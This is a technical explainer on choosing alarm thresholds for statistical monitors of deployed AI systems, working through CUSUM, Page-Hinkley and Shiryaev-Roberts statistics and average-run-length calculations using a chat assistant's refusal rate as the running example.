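# Setting alarm thresholds for deployed AI systems with CUSUM and the average run length

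## What a monitor of a deployed model watches, and why its threshold is hard to set

A deployed model is a trained machine learning model that people or other software regularly use to get answers, predictions or decisions. Developers test a model before release, but conditions then change as users ask new kinds of questions, facts go out of date, and engineers replace the underlying software and hardware. Monitoring means measuring the running system to notice such changes. Many monitors turn the traffic into a stream of numbers and raise an alarm when their pattern changes. Statisticians have studied this problem, called sequential change-point detection, since the 1950s, at first for factory inspection. The alarm goes off when the numbers reach a set level, called the threshold, and much of the difficulty is in choosing that level.

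### The monitored score

Statistical tests work on numbers, but a conversation with a chatbot is text. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes recording each completed interaction (the prompt, the response and any feedback from the user or a tool) and computing from it one score for the property of interest, called the monitored score. The simplest is a refusal marker, which is 1 if the model declined the request and 0 if it answered, so its average is the refusal rate. Another is an embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the distance between a new prompt and last month's typical prompt grows when people ask about unfamiliar things. A monitor can also track the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer, or a judge score, which is a grade from a second language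 model.

All of these are proxies for what the operator would rather know, such as whether the answers are right. Operators rely on proxies because correct labels for production traffic often arrive late or never, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources. Because the score is only a proxy, a shift in it can be harmless.

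Suppose a chat assistant receives 10,000 requests a day and refuses 2% of them, about 200. One day the refusal rate doubles to 4%. What might have caused the increase?

### Where a change can come from

The requests may have changed while the model stayed the same. After a chemical accident in the news, for instance, thousands of people ask about toxic gases, and the model refuses more requests even though its refusal policy hasn't changed. Naveed and colleagues call a shift in the distribution of inputs "feature drift".

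Another kind of change, called concept drift, alters which outputs are correct for given inputs. If a government raises a tax allowance on 1 January, people ask the same question as in December and the model gives the same answer, which is now wrong. The refusal rate stays the same, and every other score the monitor computes from prompts and responses alone may stay the same too. Detecting concept drift requires up-to-date correct answers, which is probably why only two of the 94 sources monitor it.

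Finally, the model or its surroundings may have changed. Xie lists updates to the model and changes to its tools, its refusal policy and the retrieval system that fetches documents for it. For example, in August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of degraded answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the trouble first looked like normal variation in performance but turned out to be three separate infrastructure bugs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that the bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

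An alarm on the refusal rate shows only that the distribution of the score has moved. Someone still has to find out why, since the chemical accident and the software bug can both set it off. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, tracing a problem to its cause is the most frequently reported difficulty, appearing in 31 sources.

### Why an ordinary significance test fails when repeated

A simple alarm compares each new batch of traffic with older traffic in a significance test at the 5% level. When nothing has changed, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Many researchers accept that risk for a single experiment, but a monitor repeats the test for as long as the model runs. If the tests are independent, the first false alarm comes after 1/0.05 = 20 tests on average, and the probability of at least one within 100 tests is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

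A monitor can check the assistant 100 times a day by splitting its 10,000 daily requests into batches of 100. At a refusal rate of 2%, a batch contains two refusals on average, and the chance of five or more is 5.1%, close to the conventional 5% significance level. A monitor that alarms at five refusals will therefore go off about five times a day when nothing is wrong.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for multiple tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so that number must be known in advance. A monitor keeps testing with no set end. If the tests are independent and each has the same chance of a false alarm, however small, a false alarm is certain eventually. The operator can only choose how long the monitor should run, on average, before one occurs.

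Default settings make the problem worse because they were designed for a single comparison. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public table of census records and drew each day's batch from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. One detector was the population stability index, which sorts a feature's values into ten bins and compares each bin's share of the new batch with its share of the reference data. At the usual threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on an average of 12.2 days with batches of 150, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. The false alarm rate at a fixed threshold depends on batch size because, with ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives the index an average value of roughly 9 divided by the batch size. That is 0.18 for 50 records, just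 under the threshold, and 0.045 for 200.

Singh's study is a small simulation on one dataset. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list identical counts with and without it. The finding about the stability index is more reliable because it follows from the size of the sampling noise.

### False alarms against delay

The pre-change distribution, or baseline, is the distribution of the monitored score under normal conditions. The post-change distribution replaces it at some unknown moment. For the refusal marker, the chance of a 1 is 2% before the change and 4% after it. The textbook theory assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) before the change and again after it, which means that within each period every observation comes from the same distribution, regardless of the values of the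 others.

The monitor computes a statistic from the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time the statistic reaches the threshold b. The alarm time is a stopping time, meaning the decision to stop at a given observation depends only on the data received by then. Two averages measure how well the rule performs. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of observations between a change and the alarm.

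Raising the threshold lengthens both. The table shows this effect for the assistant under the rule that checks each batch of 100 requests separately. The figures assume that requests are i.i.d. and that the change occurs at the start of a batch.

| Refusals in a batch that trigger the alarm | ARL at a 2% refusal rate | Average delay once the rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 2,000 requests (4.7 hours) | 270 requests (39 minutes) |
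| 8 or more | 107,000 requests (10.7 days) | 2,100 requests (5 hours) |
| 10 or more | 2.9 million requests (290 days) | 14,600 requests (35 hours) |

Moving the trigger from five refusals to ten makes false alarms about 1,500 times rarer and detection about 54 times slower. The best row depends on how bad a wasted investigation is compared with an extra day of faulty refusals, which can't be determined from statistics.

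The rule causes part of the delay in the last row because it tests each batch separately. Several consecutive batches with six or seven refusals each should be suspicious, but the rule does not combine their evidence. Larger batches pool more evidence, but a monitor that counts once a day cannot raise an alarm until the day ends. CUSUM, the classical statistic for this problem, avoids this trade-off by carrying evidence forward from one observation to the next.

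The table also assumes that the operator knows the baseline is exactly 2%, that the new rate is 4%, and that requests are independent. As Xie points out, successive scores in real traffic depend on one another because users adapt to earlier responses, and tools and retrieved documents feed back into later prompts.

### How practitioners set thresholds

In practice, few thresholds come from a calculation like the one above. Naveed and colleagues found that threshold configuration is among the most widely covered monitoring techniques, but that it is often only partly automated, with people making the remaining choices. Fifteen of their sources report poor alerts and badly set thresholds, including alert fatigue, in which engineers stop reacting because so many alarms are false. Nineteen sources propose partial solutions, such as thresholds that adapt to recent data, but the review still lists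 a principled balance between sensitivity and false alarms as an open problem. Operators can seldom learn from the literature how a product's default settings behave. Of the 78 sources that present a method or a tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

Practitioners reported similar problems to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) draws on three NIST workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers. It describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring after deployment as "nascent" and lists "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" among the gaps. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established baselines at all, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a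 review or a correction. The report lists detecting drift as a separate barrier and how often to monitor as an open question. One participant found it unclear what the plan is once a monitor has detected an anomaly.

The opinions Rao and colleagues collected are good evidence that many people who run these systems have no procedure for setting a threshold. Their document neither provides such a procedure nor measures how often existing monitors fail.

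In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) investigated whether companies that serve models over the internet change them without telling their customers. They polled 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each request costs very little because it contains only the letter "x" and asks for one token, a word or word fragment, in reply. Along with the token, some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary from hour to hour even when the model stays the same, because other customers' requests share the same hardware and successive requests may go to different machines.

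To distinguish a change from noise, the researchers averaged each token's log probability over 24 consecutive samples, did the same for the adjacent 24, and took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They flagged a change when this statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 samples and the statistic itself exceeded 1.0. The first condition guards against false alarms on noisy endpoints, and the second filters out small shifts. The rule produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

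The paper does not derive its threshold of 12 or state an ARL. Each hourly statistic shares 47 of its 48 samples with the next, so the values are far from independent. If they were independent draws from a normal distribution, a threshold of five standard deviations would already give only one false alarm per endpoint in about 400 years. Twelve looks like a generous safety margin, set by judgement, against noise of unknown shape. The endpoints add up to 42.8 years of observation, so even if all 37 alarms were false, each endpoint averaged only one false alarm in roughly 14 months. The number of real changes the rule missed is unknown. The team asked several providers about suspected changes, but two did not respond and two declined to give details.

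In their later study of 2026, the one that mentions the Claude bugs, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues gave more of a rationale for their threshold. They looked for prompts that a model answers with either of two first tokens, because a tiny change in the model can shift its answers towards one of them. They then sampled 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and measured how far the answers had moved from the original mix, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). They set the threshold at 0.5, roughly the distance at which a two-way split has become a single answer, and counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, and a provider's public changelog directly confirmed one of them. The researchers based the 0.5 on the form they expected a change to take and stated no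 false alarm rate for it. The persistence rule delays detection by at least four days.

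## How CUSUM accumulates evidence of a change

Unlike the batch rule, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) keeps a running total across requests. Each request moves the total up or down according to how strongly it suggests a change.

### The evidence in one request

The assistant is twice as likely to refuse a request after the change (4%) as before it (2%). Any other response has a probability of 0.96 after the change and 0.98 before, a ratio of 0.980, so it counts slightly against a change. When observations are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of each ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, is ln 2 = 0.693 for a refusal and ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206 for any other response. One refusal therefore offsets about 34 other responses.

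At a 2% refusal rate, a request contributes an average of 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0206 = −0.0063. At 4%, the average contribution is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = +0.0079.

The mean log-likelihood ratio is negative before the change and positive after it whenever the two distributions differ. Before the change, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 (here 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.96/0.98 = 0.04 + 0.96). The logarithm curve bends downwards, so the average of the logarithms is less than the logarithm of the average, which is ln 1 = 0. The same argument with the two distributions swapped shows that the mean is positive after the change.

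The size of each mean is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, identify it as the quantity that governs the trade-off between false alarms and delay. After the change, each request adds an average of 0.0079 nats of evidence for the change. This average is the KL divergence D, and a nat is the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms. In normal traffic, each request adds an average of 0.0063 nats of evidence against a change, which is the divergence in the other direction. The two values differ because each is an average over a different distribution.

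Each request to the assistant supplies little evidence of a change, about 0.0079 nats on average. If a score follows a normal distribution and its mean shifts by one standard deviation, each observation supplies 0.5 nats, about 63 times as much. But the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, which together supply 79 nats.

### From a running sum to Page's statistic

Let S be the running sum of the log-likelihood ratios, starting from zero. S drifts down in normal traffic and up after a change. An alarm that waited for S to reach a fixed positive level would detect changes slowly, because the old normal data cancel the new evidence. For example, 30 normal days take S down to about −1,900. If the refusal rate then doubles, S climbs by only 79 a day and needs 24 days just to get back to zero.

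The statistician Ewan Page avoided this in 1954 by measuring how far the sum has risen above its lowest point:

W_n = S_n − min(S_0, S_1, …, S_n)

The monitor raises an alarm the first time W reaches b. Subtracting the lowest value of S from its current value gives the largest sum over any unbroken run of observations ending now, or zero if every such sum is negative. In effect, CUSUM checks every possible change time and keeps the one that best fits a change. As Xie and colleagues explain, this amounts to substituting the maximum likelihood estimate for the unknown change time.

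The monitor doesn't need to store the past sums. When a new observation arrives, add its increment to the old W. If the result is positive, S is still above its previous minimum, so the result is the new W. If the result is negative, S has reached a new minimum and W is zero. Both cases fit in one line:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + increment), with W_0 = 0

The table follows ten requests, two of which the assistant refuses. Values are rounded to three decimal places.

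| Request | Response | Increment | Sum S | Lowest S so far | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | answered | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.021 | 0 |
| 2 | answered | −0.021 | −0.041 | −0.041 | 0 |
| 3 | answered | −0.021 | −0.062 | −0.062 | 0 |
| 4 | refused | +0.693 | 0.631 | −0.062 | 0.693 |
| 5 | answered | −0.021 | 0.611 | −0.062 | 0.673 |
| 6 | answered | −0.021 | 0.590 | −0.062 | 0.652 |
| 7 | answered | −0.021 | 0.569 | −0.062 | 0.631 |
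| 8 | answered | −0.021 | 0.549 | −0.062 | 0.611 |
| 9 | refused | +0.693 | 1.242 | −0.062 | 1.304 |
| 10 | answered | −0.021 | 1.221 | −0.062 | 1.283 |

S reaches a new low at each of the first three requests, so W stays at zero. The refusal at request 4 raises W to 0.693, the answered requests that follow lower it slightly, and the refusal at request 9 adds to what remains. S was lowest after request 3, so the best estimate is that any change began with request 4.

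A final value of 1.283 is still only slight evidence of a change. It means that the last seven responses are e^1.283 = 3.6 times as probable at a 4% refusal rate as at 2%. In normal traffic, about 1.6% of blocks of ten requests, or 16 a day, contain two or more refusals. The threshold must therefore be well above 1.3, and how far above depends on the ARL the operator wants. If there are no more refusals, W will return to zero after 63 answered requests.

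Page built on the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes how Wald's test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the sum leaves an interval, then accepts one hypothesis if the sum left at the top and the other if it left at the bottom. This suits a question with one answer for the whole sample, but a monitor's traffic may be normal today and abnormal tomorrow, so a verdict of "normal" can't be final. CUSUM works like repeated Wald tests with the lower limit at zero. Whenever the sum falls to zero, the current test ends in favour of "no change" and a new one begins.

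*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reports that Page wanted a scheme that was easy to run and performed well, rather than one with a proof of optimality. Other statisticians supplied the proofs decades later.

### Scores on a continuous scale, and the slack k

Many monitored scores are measurements rather than yes-or-no markers. Suppose that the score follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ, and that its mean moves from μ0 to μ1. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is then

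(μ1 − μ0)/σ² × (x − (μ0 + μ1)/2)

The first factor is a constant that only changes the scale. What matters is whether x lies above or below the midpoint between the two means. In units of standard deviations, with z = (x − μ0)/σ, the recursion for an increase becomes

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + z_n − k)

where the slack k is half the shift that the operator wants to detect. On average, the increment is −k before a shift of the target size and +k after it. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, recommend basing k on the smallest shift worth detecting quickly.

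This recursion detects only increases. To catch decreases, the operator runs a second, lower statistic that adds −z − k, and the monitor raises an alarm when either statistic reaches the threshold. Suppose a judge model's grades average 7 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the operator wants to notice a fall of one point. That fall is half a standard deviation, and k is half of that, or 0.25. An answer graded 5 has z = −1 and adds 0.75 to the lower statistic. The refusal rate also needs a lower statistic, since a fall from 2% to 1% could mean that a safety filter has stopped working. That statistic would subtract 0.693 for each refusal and add 0.0102 for any other response.

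The online chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a common textbook design that targets a shift of one standard deviation with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5. Its two-sided ARL is 465 observations, but that figure assumes a normal distribution and doesn't apply to refusals. At a 2% refusal rate, the refusal marker's standard deviation is 0.14, so a single refusal lies seven standard deviations above the mean and would trigger an alarm at once. The Gaussian increments are still almost the same as the exact ones, apart from their scale, because the exact log-likelihood ratio for the refusal marker is proportional to x − 0.0289 and the Gaussian recipe uses x − 0.03.

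A simple formula may fit badly when each score is made of many numbers. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single response to detect when a language model starts making things up. When the increments came from Gaussian distributions fitted to 33 features of each token, the detection delay was 41 tokens, far above the theoretical minimum. The paper's alternative is to learn the increment by training a neural network to tell faithful tokens from hallucinated ones. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, pushes such a network's output towards the log-likelihood ratio.

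### The Page-Hinkley test in drift-detection software

Machine learning engineers often know CUSUM as the Page-Hinkley test, named after Page and David Hinkley, who studied the method in 1971. The test keeps a running sum of x − μ0 − k, subtracts the sum's lowest value so far, and compares the difference with a threshold. Franck and colleagues point out that this is mathematically equivalent to the recursion in quality-control textbooks.

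In practice, quality engineers take μ0 from a target or preliminary data and choose the threshold to give a particular ARL. But papers on drift detection mostly use the average of all observations so far as μ0, and Franck and colleagues found that they discuss how much the score normally varies little or not at all. *NOMAD* (2025), for instance, calls the threshold "user-defined" and says only that a smaller one detects drift faster and may give more false alarms.

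A threshold can be interpreted only relative to the score's standard deviation, and default values differ widely. CapyMOA's *PageHinkley*, a detector in a Python library for data streams, uses a threshold of 50 and a slack of 0.005. ADAMS, a data-processing package, uses 4 and 0.05. The module *change_detection.tornado.page_hinkley* (Haug, 2022), whose code is adapted from an older framework called Tornado, also uses a threshold of 50, and its entry for the threshold reads "Todo (left unspecified by the Tornado library)".

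An example in CapyMOA's documentation runs the detector with default settings on 999 values that are 0 or 1, followed by 1,001 values between 4 and 7. The detector raises an alarm on the 16th value after the change and a second alarm 671 observations later, although the distribution hasn't changed again. The default slack of 0.005 is so small compared with the standard deviation of 1.1 after the change that it barely pulls the statistic back down, and the statistic reaches the threshold of 50 by chance about once in 2,000 observations. The same settings would almost never give a false alarm on the refusal marker, which varies much less, but with a known baseline of 2%, they would take about 3,300 requests, or eight hours, to detect the doubling.

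Menelaus, another open-source library, multiplies its default Page-Hinkley threshold of 20 by the running mean of the score. For the refusal marker, that gives a threshold of 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, but a single refusal adds 0.97 to the sum. The detector cannot raise an alarm during its first 30 requests, but after that nearly every refusal would trigger it. It resets after each alarm, so the assistant's operator would get roughly 100 false alarms a day.

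The separate CUSUM detector in Menelaus divides by the standard deviation. Its default slack is 0.005, and its default threshold is 5 in the code but 50 in the accompanying description. The textbook design also has a threshold of 5, but its slack is 0.5, which is 100 times larger. For normally distributed scores, the smaller slack reduces the ARL from 465 observations to about 20, not counting the 30 observations after each reset when the detector can't raise an alarm. The Menelaus tutorial *Change Detection Examples* reports an "apparently erroneous detection" by CUSUM and suggests that the threshold settings may be too sensitive.

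It is better to choose the settings on data known to contain no change. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on radio interference, compares its own detector with a two-sided Page-Hinkley test tuned this way. The test's slack of 0.3 and threshold of 10 were chosen on 20 data series that contain no change and are separate from the evaluation data. With these settings, the test gives no more false alarms than the paper's detector, so their detection delays can be compared fairly.

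### The Shewhart chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic

The Shewhart chart, which is older and simpler than CUSUM, compares only the latest observation with the threshold. Walter Shewhart invented it at Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system. The first record of the chart is an internal memo of 16 May 1924 (Hindle, 2024, *Shewhart's Great Discovery*). Western Electric's inspection engineers joined the new Bell Laboratories in January 1925, according to *Some Comments on the History of Statistics in New Jersey* (1989).

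A Shewhart chart is useless for single requests to the assistant because the log-likelihood ratio takes only two values, so the chart alarms either at every refusal or never. It becomes workable when refusals are counted in batches of 100 requests, as in the batch rule with a trigger of eight refusals. Suppose three consecutive batches contain six, seven and six refusals. The chart does not alarm, but the batches add 2.2, 2.9 and 2.2 to CUSUM, a total of about 7.4. A single batch with eight refusals triggers the chart but adds only 3.6 to CUSUM.

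The Shewhart chart has an advantage when a change is large and sudden. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given false alarm rate, the chart maximises the probability of detecting a change at the moment it happens. CUSUM has the greatest advantage when the change is small and lasting, because no single observation or batch stands out.

The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic accumulates evidence too, but it adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change times, where CUSUM keeps only the largest. It also has a simple recursion:

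R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × likelihood ratio, with R_0 = 0

For the assistant, the likelihood ratio is 2 for a refusal and 0.980 for any other response. After the ten requests in the table, R is 24.4. A change at request 1 contributes 3.4 to this sum, a change at request 4 contributes 3.6, and a change at request 10 contributes 0.98. CUSUM uses only the largest term, 3.6, whose logarithm is the 1.283 in the last row. R also includes the other terms, and the first four change times fit the data almost equally well. Because R is a sum of ratios rather than a logarithm, its threshold is on a different scale from b.

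The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, R, comes from work by Albert Shiryaev in the early 1960s. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, explain that Shiryaev treated the change time as random, with the same small probability p of a change at each observation. The best rule under that assumption raises an alarm when the probability that the change has already happened, given the data, exceeds a set level. Operators rarely know p. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, show that Shiryaev's statistic becomes R as p shrinks towards zero and all change times become equally likely in advance. S. W. Roberts studied this version for separate observations in 1966. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts are each optimal under a different definition of average delay.

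## How the average run length sets the threshold

CUSUM can run with any positive threshold b, so an operator needs a way to choose one. Operators usually decide how often a false alarm is acceptable, express that as an average run length (ARL), and calculate the b that gives that ARL.

### From an alarm budget to an average run length

Let T be the number of observations up to and including the one that raises the alarm. The ARL is E_∞[T], the expected value of T when the change lies infinitely far in the future. Xie and colleagues define the false alarm rate as 1/ARL. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky point out that if the monitor returns to zero after every alarm, the ARL is also the mean time between consecutive false alarms, because each run has the same distribution.

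Operators think in days, and the conversion is a multiplication:

ARL = observations per day × days between false alarms

Suppose the team behind the chat assistant can accept one wasted investigation every ten days. At 10,000 requests a day, that means an ARL of 100,000 requests.

The ARL is counted in whatever units the monitor scores. At 10,000 requests a day, a budget of one false alarm every ten days is an ARL of 100,000 requests. If the monitor scores batches of 100 requests, the same budget is an ARL of 1,000 batches. If a judge model grades only 5% of the traffic, or 500 responses a day, it is an ARL of 5,000 grades. The ARL needed to meet the budget also depends on traffic volume. If traffic doubles to 20,000 requests a day and nobody changes the threshold, the ARL is still 100,000 requests, but false alarms now come every five days on average.

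### A threshold that guarantees the ARL

When the increments are log-likelihood ratios, a very simple bound holds:

ARL ≥ e^b

The proof uses the recursion of the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × likelihood ratio. In normal traffic the likelihood ratio averages 1, whatever came before, so the expected value of R_n is 1 + R_{n−1}. R therefore grows by one per observation on average, which makes R_n − n a martingale, a process with no tendency to rise or fall. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which average zero under any rule for quitting by a fixed time.

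Now let CUSUM run until it raises an alarm or until observation n, whichever comes first. This is a rule for quitting by a fixed time, so at that moment the expected value of R equals the expected number of observations used:

E[R] = E[min(T, n)]

If the run ended in an alarm, W had reached b, which means that the likelihood ratio for some change time was at least e^b. R is a sum of positive terms that includes this one, so R was at least e^b too. If the run ended without an alarm, R was still positive. Together these give

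E[min(T, n)] ≥ e^b × P(T ≤ n)

As n grows, the probability of an alarm by observation n approaches 1 and the left side approaches the ARL, which proves the bound. (If the probability stayed below 1, some runs would never end and the ARL would be infinite.)

For the assistant, setting e^b = 100,000 gives b = ln 100,000 = 11.5. Seventeen refusals in a row would take W from zero past this level. The threshold grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so adding 2.3 to b makes false alarms ten times rarer. If traffic doubled, keeping the rate at one false alarm in ten days would add only 0.69 to b.

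The operator can use this bound without simulations or tables, and it holds for any score whose baseline is known exactly. It requires only that the likelihood ratio average 1 given the past, so the observations need not be independent. E-detectors, which come later, build on this condition.

### Why the true ARL is larger

The ARL equals the average value of R at a false alarm. The bound replaces that average with e^b, which is too low.

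One is overshoot. W rises in jumps (a refusal adds 0.693), so it usually lands above the threshold. At a false alarm, e^W averages about 1.25 times e^b.

The other, which matters far more here, is the gap between the largest term, which CUSUM uses, and the sum of all the terms, which is R. Each request carries so little evidence that a change at one request is hard to distinguish from a change 50 requests earlier, so many terms are nearly as large as the largest. On average, R is about 160 times the largest term.

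The two factors multiply to about 200, so with b = 11.5 the assistant's true ARL is about 20 million requests. The team would get a false alarm every five and a half years on average, instead of every ten days as it had asked.

Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, give a formula for this factor when b is large:

ARL ≈ e^b / (D × γ²)

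Here D is the KL divergence and γ is the average of e^(−overshoot) after a change. For the assistant, 1/D is 126. The overshoot cannot exceed ln 2, so γ is between 0.5 and 1, and the ARL is between 126 and 504 times e^b. γ is about 0.80, which gives the factor of 200.

Pollak and Tartakovsky checked the formula on simulated data from an exponential distribution whose mean would rise from 1 to 4 after a change. With e^b = 13, a false alarm took an average of 121 observations across 100,000 runs. The formula gives 129, and a version with more terms gives 121.2. The bound gives only 13, which is too low by a factor of nine, even though each observation carries 1.6 nats of information, about 200 times as much as a request to the assistant.

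The table compares the threshold from the bound with the one that the refusal marker really needs.

| One false alarm every | ARL in requests | b from the bound | b needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 days | 100,000 | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| 100 days | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 8.5 |
| year | 3,650,000 | 15.1 | 9.8 |

The excess is about 5.3 in all but the first row. After the refusal rate doubles, W climbs by 0.0079 per request, so it needs roughly 670 more requests to make up the excess. At 10,000 requests a day, that delays the alarm by 1.6 hours, which many teams would accept to avoid further calculation. At 100 requests a day, the delay is almost a week.

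### Siegmund's correction for normally distributed scores

When scores follow a normal distribution, a short formula closely approximates the true ARL. It applies to the CUSUM statistic that adds z − k for each observation. Quality-control texts call this statistic's threshold h and measure it in standard deviations. Multiplying h by 2k gives the threshold on the log-likelihood scale, b = 2kh.

The derivation begins by replacing the sum of separate observations with Brownian motion, a continuous random path with the same drift and variance. A continuous path meets the threshold exactly, without overshoot, and its ARL has a closed form:

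(e^(2kh) − 2kh − 1) / (2k²)

With the textbook settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, the uncorrected diffusion approximation gives an average run length of 285 observations, but the true figure is about 930. Siegmund (1983), in *Corrected Diffusion Approximations and Their Applications*, calls this approximation "very poor" when the drift is negative, as it is in normal traffic.

The error comes from the jumps. When the drift is small, a sum of normal observations lands on average 0.583 standard deviations beyond the upper limit when it crosses. It also falls 0.583 below zero, on average, before CUSUM resets it. Siegmund's remedy is to keep the Brownian formula and move the limits apart by both amounts, which means replacing h with h + 1.166:

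ARL ≈ (e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²)

For k = 0.5 and h = 5, the exponent is 6.166 and e^6.166 is 476.3. Subtracting 7.166 leaves 469.1, and dividing by 0.5 gives 938 observations, within 1% of the true value.

These figures are for a monitor that detects change in one direction. In a two-sided monitor, the false alarm rates of the two statistics add: 1/938 + 1/938 = 1/469. Each side therefore needs twice the ARL that the operator wants overall (Bourazas, 2026, in *Statistical Process Control*).

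In the judge model example, with k = 0.25, a two-sided ARL of 100,000 grades requires an ARL of 200,000 on each side. Siegmund's formula gives h = 19.1, compared with 24.4 from the bound. Both figures rest on the assumption that the grades are normally distributed, which is doubtful because they are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and cluster near the top.

Bourazas recommends the formula for k up to about 1, and his table of exact thresholds shows that it becomes less accurate as k increases. For an ARL of 1,000, the exact thresholds are h = 5.071 at k = 0.5, h = 2.665 at k = 1 and h = 1.708 at k = 1.5. With these thresholds, Siegmund's formula gives 1,008, 1,059 and 1,232 observations. The error grows because a larger k means a stronger drift, and 0.583 is the right overshoot only when the drift is small. Monitors of AI traffic mostly look for small shifts across many observations, where the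 formula works well.

### Markov chains, integral equations and simulation

D. Brook and D. A. Evans published a more general method in 1972. It treats the CUSUM statistic as a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its present value and chance. Let ℓ_i be the expected number of observations until a false alarm when the statistic is at level i. The next observation uses up one, and then the statistic is at some new level j, so

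ℓ_i = 1 + Σ_j q_ij ℓ_j

where q_ij is the probability of moving from level i to level j in normal traffic. The sum covers only levels below the threshold, because nothing remains to be counted after an alarm. With one equation for each level, a computer can solve them all together, and ℓ_0 is the ARL.

The refusal marker suits this method well. One refusal offsets about 34 other responses, so the operator can round the increments to +34 and −1, which amounts to tuning CUSUM to a refusal rate of 3.92% instead of 4%. The statistic then moves only on whole numbers, and each equation has just two possible moves:

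ℓ_i = 1 + 0.02 ℓ_{i+34} + 0.98 ℓ_{i−1}

At level 0, an answered request leaves the statistic at 0, so ℓ_0 replaces ℓ_{−1}. A threshold of 312 gives 312 equations and an ARL of about 101,000 requests, while a threshold of 311 gives an ARL of about 99,000.

No whole-number threshold gives an ARL of exactly 100,000. Bourazas warns that discrete scores allow only certain ARLs, but here neighboring ARLs differ by only 2%. The gaps are much larger for the batch rule, where requiring one more refusal to trigger an alarm multiplies the ARL several times over.

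A continuous score has no natural levels. The operator can divide the range from 0 to b into narrow cells and treat each as a level, which makes the answer approximate, or write the same reasoning as an integral equation. If ℓ(x) is the expected remaining time from the value x, and the increment has density f and cumulative distribution F, then

ℓ(x) = 1 + ℓ(0) F(−x) + ∫₀ᵇ ℓ(y) f(y − x) dy

The three terms account for the observation just used, the case where the statistic drops to zero, and the case where it moves to a value y below the threshold.

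Such equations can rarely be solved exactly. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures*, replace the integral with a weighted sum over a grid of points, which gives a set of linear equations like those of the Markov chain. They tested this on the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, using grids of 10,000 and 100,000 points, and the results agreed with a million simulated runs to within 0.5%. They explain that CUSUM needs only a small change to the equation.

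Statistical software already does this for normal scores. JMP solves the integral equation with 24 well-chosen points, according to its *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026). For the free language R, R Documentation's *xcusum.arl* describes a function that computes the ARL and lists published values to check it against. For k = 0.5 and h = 3, one published value is 117.4, while Siegmund's formula gives 118.6. An operator needs to find the threshold for a chosen ARL, and a companion function does this. Knoth uses it in an example in *xcusum.ad*.

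The Markov chain and integral equation methods both require the distribution of the increment in normal traffic, and both treat observations as independent. Embedding distances and classifier outputs seldom follow a known distribution, so simulation is the natural choice for them. The operator draws scores at random from stored normal traffic, feeds them to CUSUM until it raises an alarm, records the run length, and repeats. The average of these run lengths estimates the ARL, though any error in the stored sample carries over to the estimate.

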